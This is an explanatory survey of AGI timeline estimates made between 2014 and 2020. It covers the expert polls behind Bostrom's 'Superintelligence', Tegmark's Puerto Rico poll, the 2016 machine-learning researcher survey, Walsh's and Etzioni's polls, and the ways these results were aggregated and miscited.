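# AGI Timeline Estimates in AI Risk Books and Researcher Interviews, 2014–2020

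## What a timeline estimate is, and what had been predicted before 2014

A timeline estimate is a statement of when machines will reach a given level of intelligence, or of how likely they are to have reached it by some year. The level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Survey researchers have mostly used the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that they coined it because existing terms would have associated their questionnaire with particular camps. Later surveys kept the term but changed its definition. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

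Between 2014 and 2020, several widely read books presented such estimates, or arguments for doing without them, to a general audience. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the physicist Max Tegmark published *Life 3.0* in 2017. *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), by the futurist Martin Ford, collects interviews with AI researchers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible* in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice* in 2020. These books discuss what could go wrong with advanced AI, and the date it arrives matters because it limits how much time there is to prepare.

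### How forecasters state a date

The simplest estimate gives a single year, without indicating how sure the forecaster is. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that human-level AI would arrive in 2029, according to *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, a catalogue from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts.

A 50% year is more informative. It is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster who gives a 50% year of 2040 therefore thinks there is an even chance that the event will not have happened by then. Readers often take this to mean "it will come in about 2040", which is a much stronger claim.

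The most complete of the common forms is a rough probability distribution, in which the forecaster gives the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. One person might answer 2035, 2040 and 2050, and another 2025, 2040 and 2200. Both give 2040 as the 50% year, but the second is much less certain about the timing, with a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2025 and a 10% chance that it takes until after 2200.

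Anyone combining many people's answers must also choose between the median and the mean. Suppose five people give 50% years of 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2500. The median, the middle answer, is 2040. The mean is 2133, more than seventy years later than four of the five expect. If the last person says 5000 instead of 2500, the mean jumps to 2633 and the median stays at 2040. Extreme answers pull the mean later, not earlier, because nobody can forecast an arrival before the present, but there is no limit on how late a forecast can be. In their 2012–13 polls, Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose any year up to 5000, and the median 50% year was 2040 and the mean 2081.

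An answer of "never" is even harder to handle. If the fifth person gives it, the answers have no mean. An analyst can count it as later than every year, which leaves the median at 2040, or drop it, which moves the median to between 2037 and 2038. The choice hardly matters when only one person in a large panel says "never", but at one conference in 2006, two voters in five did.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. For example, if a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. If it rains on forty, the forecaster was far too confident of dry weather.

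AGI can first arrive only once, so its arrival date can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2035, another gives 90%, and it arrives in 2034. The outcome favours the second forecaster, who gave it nine times the probability, but it doesn't show that the first was badly calibrated, since events with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten. Polling more people doesn't help, because all their forecasts are about the same event. Testing calibration requires many separate claims with dates that have already passed, such as predictions of when a machine would first perform a particular task.

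There is also little reason to expect experts to be good at predicting AGI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reviewed the psychological research on expert judgement and reported that experts do well on repetitive tasks, on problems that break into parts, and above all when they get quick feedback. Predicting AGI is a unique task, and feedback on it may come after the forecaster has retired. The only condition Armstrong and Sotala found clearly in the AI forecaster's favour was that everyone expects some errors.

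### Individual forecasts from Simon to Kurzweil

Early AI researchers have a reputation for wild optimism, which some of them deserved. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced many of the famous predictions to their original context. I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, guessed in 1962 that in 1978 machines would reach human level and set off explosive growth in science. By 1970 Good had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

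Other quotations are weaker evidence. Herbert Simon, another pioneer, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, and critics have repeated the line ever since. But in the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine attributed an even more extreme forecast to Minsky, that a machine would have average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the article is unreliable in other ways, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

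After about 1973 researchers grew more careful. In the collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, only three individual predictions of human-level AI date from between 1971 and 1992. Two came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz. In all three, they extrapolated computer power to the point where it would equal the brain's. Much of the later forecasting used the same reasoning. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued for a timeline of less than thirty years, largely on hardware grounds, and Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 also rests mostly on hardware. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, predicted 2028 in 2009, but he relied more on what neuroscience and AI still had to work out.

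Armstrong and Sotala's objection to the hardware argument seems to me hard to avoid. Enough computing power brings AI only if no new insight is needed, and forecasters often didn't address whether one was.

### Polls and interviews before 2012

Polling a group avoids relying on whoever happens to publish a prediction. The earliest known poll dates from 1972. The British AI researcher Donald Michie reported it in 1973, but AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran it. The poll asked 67 British and American computer scientists, among other questions, how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence at the adult human level. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% answered twenty years or less, 32% between twenty and fifty, and 42% more than fifty. (Müller and Bostrom give different percentages that add up to only 62; these are probably counts of people.)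 The median answer was therefore fifty years, or 2022.

That is less optimistic than early predictions are reputed to be. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that fifty years is longer than the thirty to forty that respondents gave in almost all later surveys. The form seems to have offered only five options, so some people who would have said thirty-five may have rounded up. Even so, sixty-three people answered the question, and only eleven other predictions are recorded from before 1980.

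Researchers of the same period were much less accurate about nearer targets. IEEE Spectrum (1974) published results from a Delphi study, a method in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's response and then revise their own. The panel of 41 AI experts expected prototypes of a universal game player, which could learn a new game from a teacher as a person would, by 1980. They expected robot tutors close to the level of a human teacher by the early 1980s, and typewriters that took dictation at normal speed by the middle of the decade. None of these arrived on schedule. The organisers had warned of a tendency to overestimate progress in the near future and underestimate it in the longer term.

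The next polls came more than thirty years after Michie's. In 2006, at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, participants voted by wireless handset on the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 votes, 18% were for dates within fifty years, 41% for "more than 50 years" and 41% for "never". A related question asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought, and 49% of 89 votes were for dates within fifty years. The questions differ, but the gap between the results is a reason not to read much into the wording of either. The audience was a mix of eminent researchers, graduate students and a few theorists.

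The AGI-09 survey polled a very different group. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on building AGI. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which it must converse well enough to be taken for a person. The corresponding dates were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam and 2045 for Nobel-quality research. When asked to imagine $100 billion in extra funding, respondents moved their dates by only a few years. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* suggests that people who attend such a conference are probably selected for optimism. A 2011 poll of 35 people at an Oxford conference, which drew some of the same sort of people, gave a later median of 2050.

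From 2011, the blogger Alexander Kruel wrote to researchers individually. In his invitation, which Gyrodiot (2020) reproduces in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, he said he was not a journalist and was conducting informal interviews for the community blog LessWrong. He asked by what years they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans, or better in some respects, at programming, engineering, mathematics and science. Legg and the neural-network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber answered. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees, of whom only 20 gave all three years.

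| Poll | Answers | Level asked about | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 63 | Adult human level | not asked | 2022 (median answer) | not asked |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Every aspect of human intelligence | not asked | after 2056 (median answer) | not asked |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford, 2011 | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
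| Kruel, from 2011 | 20 | Science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |

The three most recent rows come from small groups with a special interest in the subject, and their 50% years fall within a fifteen-year span. This agreement is less reassuring given the answers to a different question. The economist Robin Hanson had been asking AI researchers how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance to human level. Answers of 5 or 10% were typical. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 online guide to Bostrom's book, calculates that these answers imply a wait of around two hundred years. Either progress was about to speed up a great deal, which Hanson's respondents tended not to report, or at least one way of asking was producing poor answers.

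### The twenty-year cluster

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on a database of 95 timeline predictions going back to 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to one date, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and then counted the years from when the prediction was made to that date. Of 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, more than would be expected if the predictions were spread smoothly. Armstrong and Sotala call this weak evidence that experts prefer that range. Good's guesses of 16 years ahead in 1962 and 24 years ahead in 1970 both fall within it.

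They also tested a rival theory, that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths so that it can save them. The theory failed, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains why predicting a breakthrough in two decades benefits forecasters. He calls two decades a "sweet spot", near enough to hold people's attention and far enough off to allow for advances that nobody can yet describe. It is also about as long as many forecasters have left in their careers, so a bold prediction poses little risk to their reputations.

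This is plausible, but a receding date does not prove that anyone was dishonest. In 2013, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed a model in which the only evidence is how long the field has been trying. In its simplest version, the median remaining wait equals the time already spent, which was then about sixty years. An honest forecaster using it would move the 50% year two years later for every year that passed without success.

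The sample is also a problem. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in a related collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and Kruel's interviewees. People who expect AI soon are also more likely to write about it. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates up to 23 years later. In the polls in the table, the 50% years were mostly thirty years or more away when people gave them. Predictions of twenty years seem more common among people who volunteer a date than among people who are asked for one.

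## Superintelligence (2014) and its four expert polls

The 2040 date for human-level AI, which many accounts attribute to *Superintelligence*, comes from a questionnaire that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. It is not Bostrom's own forecast. Bostrom (2014) reports the answers at the end of the first chapter and then explains why he thinks they tend to be too early.

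### The respondents and the questions

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 replies. The first group had attended a meeting on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised in Thessaloniki in 2011. Most of them did no technical work, and many doubted that AI would progress easily. The second group had attended a pair of conferences on AGI in Oxford in December 2012. They mostly did technical work, and they thought the field should return to building general intelligence. The other two groups were the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers, and the hundred most-cited living authors in AI.

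Response rates ranged from 10% among the Greek researchers to 65% among people at the AGI conferences. Müller and Bostrom could reach the Greek researchers only through a mailing list, while the AGI attendees heard about the poll at the meeting and received it about ten days later. Both conference audiences knew who was asking, and the invitation said that the results would go into Bostrom's book. Anyone who belonged to two groups was counted once in each, so slightly fewer than 170 different people may have replied.

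The questionnaire defined HLMI as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that such a machine would exist, or ticked "never". They were to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their dates leave out the chance that a war or an economic collapse halts research. Without that assumption, they would probably have given somewhat later dates.

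Müller and Bostrom later thought the definition should have made clear whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. The difference could be large. A few common occupations employ a great many people, so a machine that could do the work of most employees might still fail at most occupations.

Before giving dates, respondents selected the research approaches they thought would contribute most to HLMI. The question was included partly to make them think about what HLMI required. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%, and 40% chose artificial neural networks. Their choices had no clear relation to the dates they gave. About 18% of respondents, or some thirty people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only two said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 10%. This discrepancy is hard to explain, but some of the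 thirty may have left the dates blank, and others probably misread one of the questions.

### The dates

The table gives the median answer in each group.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
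| Most-cited researchers | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Combined | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The combined 50% year of 2040 depends heavily on attendees of the AGI conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies and had the earliest median. The medians for the other three groups were 2048 or 2050. Those groups had a combined reply rate of 22%. At that rate, AGI attendees would have supplied about 25 replies. Averaging the four medians, which gives each group equal weight, produces 2047.

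Respondents within the groups disagreed far more than the medians suggest. The overall mean for the year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance was 2081, with a standard deviation of 153 years. Even among the most-cited researchers, the mean was 2072, 22 years later than their median.

Two people (1.2%) answered "never" for the 10% year, seven (4.1%) for the 50% year and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% year. Someone who answered "never" for the 90% year may think only that the probability of HLMI will never reach 90%, not that HLMI will never arrive. The same person could still give 2040 as the 50% year.

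Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This makes little difference to the 50% year, but it makes the published 90% year of 2075 too early as a summary of the whole sample's view. If the 28 "never" answers count as later than any date, the median moves from the middle of the dated answers to about 60% of the way through them.

### From human level to superintelligence

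Respondents next assumed that HLMI already existed and estimated the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimates were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty.

The AGI attendees again raised the combined figure. Their median for thirty years was 90%, compared with 60% at the philosophy conference, 55% in the Greek association and 50% among the most-cited researchers. In the book, Bostrom prints only the combined figures and those of the most-cited researchers, so readers can see that the two differ but not why.

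The 75% probability of superintelligence within thirty years applies only if HLMI has arrived, so adding thirty years to 2040 does not give a 75% chance of superintelligence by 2070. A hypothetical respondent who held both median views would give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and, if it did, superintelligence a 75% chance of following within thirty years. The probability of both is 37.5%. The full probability of superintelligence by 2070 would also include cases in which HLMI arrives after 2040 and superintelligence follows quickly, but the poll data are not sufficient to calculate it.

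### Bostrom's own view

Bostrom thought the medians put too little probability on late dates. He objected in particular to the 90% year, because a 10% chance that HLMI would still not exist by 2075, "or even 2100", seemed to him too low. Even under the poll's assumption that science would continue without major disruption, he thought the problem itself might take that long.

Bostrom did not give his own year for a 50% chance of HLMI. In the preface he says only that it seems somewhat likely to arrive sometime this century. Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies AI risk, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that he and Bostrom both had later timelines for HLMI than AI scientists tended to have. But Bostrom thought superintelligence was more likely to come soon after human-level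 AI than the poll respondents did.

Bostrom chose Nils Nilsson's forecast from Kruel's interviews as an individual example. Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher and historian of the field, gave a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Bostrom called this distribution "quite representative of many experts in the area", though he stressed how widely opinions varied. Nilsson's 50% year was 15 years later than the interviews' median of 2035.

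Bostrom drew what he called a "weak conclusion" from this evidence, because the samples were small and possibly biased and, above all, the opinions themselves were unreliable. In the absence of anything better, he thought it might be reasonable to believe that HLMI had "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and a non-trivial chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later, and that superintelligence might follow fairly soon afterwards. At the least, he wrote, the subject deserved a closer look.

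### How the polls became "2040"

Müller and Bostrom, who ran the polls, introduced some of the simplification themselves. Their paper concludes that experts thought AI would probably reach "overall human ability" by 2040–50, although the questionnaire had asked only about AI's ability to do most professions. They also stressed that they wanted to gauge perceptions, not make well-founded predictions.

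Bostrom presented the result to a larger audience in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He gave the median as "2040 or 2050", depending on the group, and added that "nobody really knows". But he described the target as the ability to do "almost any job", a higher bar than the polls' standard of most professions.

Others changed more. Haas (2015), in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, a short Future of Life Institute post about the talk, wrote that Bostrom "posits we will hit ASI [artificial superintelligence] by 2040 or 2050". This mistakenly attributes the respondents' view to Bostrom, replaces human-level AI with superintelligence, and turns an even chance into a prediction.

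The popular blog Wait But Why kept all three dates but labelled them the median "optimistic", "realistic" and "pessimistic" years. These labels make the 50% year look like the one experts expected and the other two look like unlikely extremes. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* lists the polls under the single year 2040, though its description also mentions the 10% year.

On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Will superintelligent machines destroy humanity* discussed a review of the book that had mistaken the 10% probability for a share of researchers, in a sentence beginning "About 10 percent of A.I. researchers believe". A median 10% year of 2022 means that half the respondents saw at least a 10% chance of HLMI by then, and it doesn't show how many thought HLMI likely. However, one reader went back to the graph in the paper and found that about one respondent in ten had given a 50%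 year of around 2020 or earlier, so the reviewer seems to have been roughly right by accident.

Specialists also made mistakes. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* repeats the combined figures of 2022, 2040 and 2075 in the row for the most-cited researchers, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* contains the same error. Both give these researchers' 50% year as 2040, but their answer was 2050.

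### Were the respondents typical?

People who think HLMI is impossible, or a confused idea, have little reason to answer a survey about when it will arrive. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI who had given a keynote in Thessaloniki, refused to answer, telling Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time".

Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether people who hadn't replied expected HLMI later than those who had. They picked 28 non-respondents, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited list, and pressed them by personal email. Three answered. The two from the most-cited list gave earlier dates than their group's median, while the one from the philosophy conference gave later ones. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, though they admitted that the sample was tiny. It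 is hardly a test, since 25 of the 28 didn't answer and the most determined sceptics were probably among them.

The large share of AGI attendees is a more serious problem, because people who expect general AI soon are more likely to work on it. Muehlhauser considered the most-cited group the only one in any HLMI survey up to 2016 that consisted mostly of AI scientists, wasn't dominated by HLMI enthusiasts and had an objective criterion for membership, but that group supplied only 29 replies. In a separate collection of public predictions, *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* found that AGI researchers' predictions looked like the more optimistic half of AI researchers' predictions in general. It estimated that selection could shift a median by a few decades at most. It also raised the possibility that people who work on general AI expect it sooner because they understand it better.

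The computer scientist Toby Walsh put the same question to people who didn't specialise in AGI. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he surveyed 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts, using Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 for the AI authors and 2065 for the roboticists. Walsh also polled readers of an article about AI on the news site The Conversation, most of them presumably not experts, and their median was 2039. Müller and Bostrom's combined median of 2040 was much closer to the readers' median than to either expert group's.

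Walsh's numbers also need some caution. Before dating HLMI, his respondents sorted seventy occupations by whether machines were likely to take them over, which may have made them think harder about the obstacles. They also chose from a short list of years. Even so, his results and the table both suggest that ordinary AI researchers expect HLMI later than AGI attendees do. Without the AGI attendees, the 50% year in the 2012–13 polls moves to about 2050, and ordinary AI researchers in a larger sample put it about a decade later.

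### Can AI researchers forecast AI?

Even a representative sample of experts could be wrong. In his article for the World Economic Forum, Muehlhauser pointed out that AI scientists are experts at building practical systems, not at long-term forecasting, and that their record of predicting AI progress was mixed at best. A review of more than a thousand technology forecasts had suggested that extrapolating measured trends usually works better than asking experts. For HLMI, though, the obvious trend to extrapolate is computing power, which leaves out algorithms. Muehlhauser concluded that confidence that HLMI was far off deserved as much suspicion as confidence that it was near.

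In his 2016 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser later suggested that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may generally say ten to fifty years. Less than ten seems too soon when nobody can see a path to it, and more than fifty seems overconfident unless they can name a particular obstacle. If so, a median of 2040 or 2050 might mostly reflect how people respond when they don't know.

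Bostrom had already conceded much of this when he listed the unreliability of the opinions as the main reason not to read too much into them. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* judges predictions about AI to be less reliable than many other kinds but "still potentially fairly informative". Muehlhauser agreed that the polls carried some information, since experts might have agreed that HLMI was at least a century away, and they hadn't. His own 70% interval ran from about 10 to 120 years. The polls seem to be decent evidence that informed people did not consider HLMI this century absurd, but they offer little support for any particular decade.

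### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

The best-known challenge came from Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI. In March 2016, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) polled 193 of its fellows, who are honoured for sustained contributions to the field, on his behalf. The AAAI asked them when we would achieve superintelligence, quoting Bostrom's earlier definition of it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Eighty fellows replied.

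| Time until superintelligence | Fellows | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| 10 to 25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| More than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

The 41% response rate was higher than the 29% that Müller and Bostrom got from the most-cited researchers, and Walsh notes that Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig were among those who replied. Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review, under a headline denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and by that standard 92.5% of the fellows had dismissed the danger. News outlets repeated the message. Mike Brown, for example, wrote on the news site Inverse that the survey suggested "we have little to worry about".

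The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. They pointed out that this poll didn't ask about danger, whereas Müller and Bostrom's did. More than half of the most-cited researchers who answered Müller and Bostrom's poll gave at least a 15% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be bad or catastrophic. Bostrom's case also didn't depend on an early date, since he had written that his argument did not include the claim that a breakthrough was near.

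Dafoe and Russell were right that the two polls hardly conflict on dates. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had given even human-level AI less than a 50% chance of arriving within 25 years, so most people should have placed superintelligence in Etzioni's "more than 25 years" category. That category was also too wide to refute anyone, since both someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 and the fellow whom BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes as expecting it to take "Centuries most likely. But not never." would have chosen it.

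But they went too far in calling Etzioni's results "entirely consistent" with Bostrom's. A quarter of the AAAI fellows said "never", compared with 4.1% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents on the 50% question. Superintelligence is a harder target than HLMI, which could explain part of the gap, and the fellows may have been more sceptical. Walsh suggested using the 90% question for the comparison instead. There, 16.5% had said "never", and he found the two polls similar. He added that Etzioni's question was too ambiguous, and its categories too broad, to support many conclusions.

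## Conference polls and larger surveys behind the books of 2015 to 2018

More than two thirds of the replies in the 2012–13 polls came from conference audiences. Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* relied on another conference poll, but by the time the book appeared, two larger surveys had reached researchers with no special interest in AGI. Both put the chance of AGI by around 2060 at 50%. Robin Hanson asked researchers about past progress instead of future dates, and thought AGI was centuries away.

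### Life 3.0 and the Puerto Rico poll

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) reports a poll of the AI researchers at a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. Their median year for at least a 50% chance of human-level AGI was 2055, though some guessed hundreds of years or more. Tegmark does not mention how many people answered. He defines human-level AGI as the ability to accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans, which is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions".

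The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* describes the same poll in a nearly identical passage but gives the median as 2045. One of the two dates is presumably a mistake. Anyone citing the book should use 2055, but the ten-year discrepancy is as large as the gap in 2012–13 between the AGI attendees and the most-cited researchers.

The institute, which Tegmark co-founded in 2014, organised the conference to draw leading AI researchers into a discussion of AI safety. It excluded journalists, charged no fee and held the event at a beach resort in January. The guests included Bostrom, Legg, Vinge, Armstrong and Muehlhauser, who had all already published or studied timelines. The poll covered only the AI researchers present, but it may still have the same selection problem as the earlier polls at AGI conferences.

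Tegmark cites the poll to show that "the world's leading experts disagree, so we simply don't know", not to argue for its median date. He treats certainty in either direction as a myth. Among his examples of disagreement is the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who told him in December 2014 that he was 100% sure human-level AGI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. When Tegmark asked by email whether he meant 99%, Brooks kept his answer at 100%. Most of those Tegmark calls digital utopians, who expect and welcome AGI, thought it might take twenty to a hundred years. Tegmark's own camp, which wants research on making AI beneficial, regarded superhuman AGI as likely this century.

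### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, tried to avoid the selection problem by choosing a population in advance. In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2015. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views about AGI would have no special reason to accept. Of those contacted, 352 (21%) responded. This was the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series that AI Impacts has continued.

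They also compared respondents with a random sample of 399 people who hadn't replied. On average, respondents had fewer citations and had been in the field for 8.6 years, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents. Neither citations nor seniority predicted a respondent's dates for HLMI, so these differences probably did little to bias the results. The two groups may still have held different opinions, but this check is much better than Müller and Bostrom's attempt, which relied on three late replies.

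Grace and colleagues defined HLMI more strictly, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt.

The method of combining answers also changed. Müller and Bostrom had taken the median of the years respondents gave for a 50% chance. In 2016 each respondent gave three points, such as the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve of rising probability to each person's points, then averaged the curves. The average reached 50% after 45 years, in 2061, and 10% after nine, in 2025.

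This kind of average lets a confident minority determine the early dates. If one respondent in ten were certain of HLMI by 2025 and the other nine ruled it out, the average for 2025 would still be 10%. The actual answers were nearly that far apart. On the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander noted that several respondents were practically certain of HLMI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100.

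The form of the question also affected the answers. Some respondents chose years to match fixed probabilities, as in the earlier polls, and others gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 25 and 50 years. People who chose years gave earlier dates, although the two formats should logically produce the same curve. Their median 50% year was 2057, according to AI Impacts' *Some survey results*, and this is the figure to compare with Müller and Bostrom's 2040. Grace was surprised that the date was later, given how much machine learning had advanced since the previous survey, but less so in light of the new definition. Her team had adopted it partly because they feared that people had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance.

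A separate group, asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, gave a 50% chance of it happening within 122 years. Respondents gave a median 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of HLMI, the same as Müller and Bostrom had found for a similar question in their earlier polls.

A third of respondents said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about when HLMI would be developed, and 39% said "a lot" or "a great deal". The respondents were experts in machine learning, but many had no settled view on its long-term future.

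The result held up when Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise in late 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress*, recontacting people from the 2016 survey and questioning new ones. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines could do every or almost every task that humans can currently do, and the new respondents' views were similar to those from 2016. This makes it unlikely that the 2061 estimate depended on who happened to reply in 2016, but it is not evidence that the date was right.

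### Researchers from Asia and North America

Grace and colleagues found that forecasts differed most by where respondents had been undergraduates. Those from Asia collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those from North America. For China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 and 76 years. Many of the researchers from Asia were studying or working elsewhere by the time of the survey, so the split does not match where people worked.

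Forecasts for particular jobs offer a clue to what the two groups disagreed about.

| Years until machines could do the work (50% chance) | Asia | North America |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 123.6 |
| Every task (HLMI) | 30 | 74 |

The two groups gave almost the same date for truck driving and differed by about ten to fifteen years on the other three jobs, but their HLMI estimates were 44 years apart. They may have had similar views of what AI could soon do but extrapolated from them to "every task" very differently. Both groups' answers were inconsistent, since they expected HLMI, which would include AI research, decades before machines could do an AI researcher's job.

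Respondents' dates correlated with where they had gone to university but not with how often other researchers cited them, which is a problem for treating the survey as a measure of expertise. The overall figure also depends on the mix of respondents, about 31% of whom had studied in Asia and 25% in North America. If a later survey reached more researchers from Asia, its 50% year could move earlier even if no one had changed their mind.

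### Walsh's survey and 2062

Walsh ran his survey in January and February 2017, using Müller and Bostrom's original definition of HLMI. He also asked respondents by what year they saw a 10% chance of HLMI, and by what year a 90% chance.

| Group | Answers | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at AI conferences | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
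| Readers of The Conversation | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

These years look more precise than they are. Respondents could choose only 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" or "never", so nobody answered 2061. Walsh calculated each median by interpolating between the two nearest options. For example, if 40% of a group chose 2050 or earlier and 60% chose 2075 or earlier, the median would fall halfway between, in the middle of 2062. With options 25 years apart, the four-year gap between the AI authors' and roboticists' medians means very little. The experts' 90% years are even less reliable because they fall after 2100, where the form had no later date to interpolate towards, so they depend on whatever end point Walsh assumed.

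The gap between experts and readers is too large for the answer options to explain. The readers had come to the questionnaire from an article about a program that had just beaten top poker players, which may have encouraged early dates. But Americans also gave early dates in a July 2017 pilot survey described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*. The median respondent gave a 44% chance of human-level AI by 2027 and 62% by 2037, which puts the 50% year around 2030. That survey defined human-level AI as matching only an average person's intelligence, an easier target than Walsh's.

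Walsh's main subject was jobs. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated in 2013 that 47% of US employment was at risk of automation within two decades. They used a model trained on seventy occupations that participants in a small workshop had labelled by hand, marking 37 as at risk. When Walsh gave his respondents the same list, the readers also marked a median of 37, compared with 33 for the AI authors and 29 for the roboticists. People who expected HLMI later tended to mark fewer occupations, so their dates were at least consistent with their views about automation.

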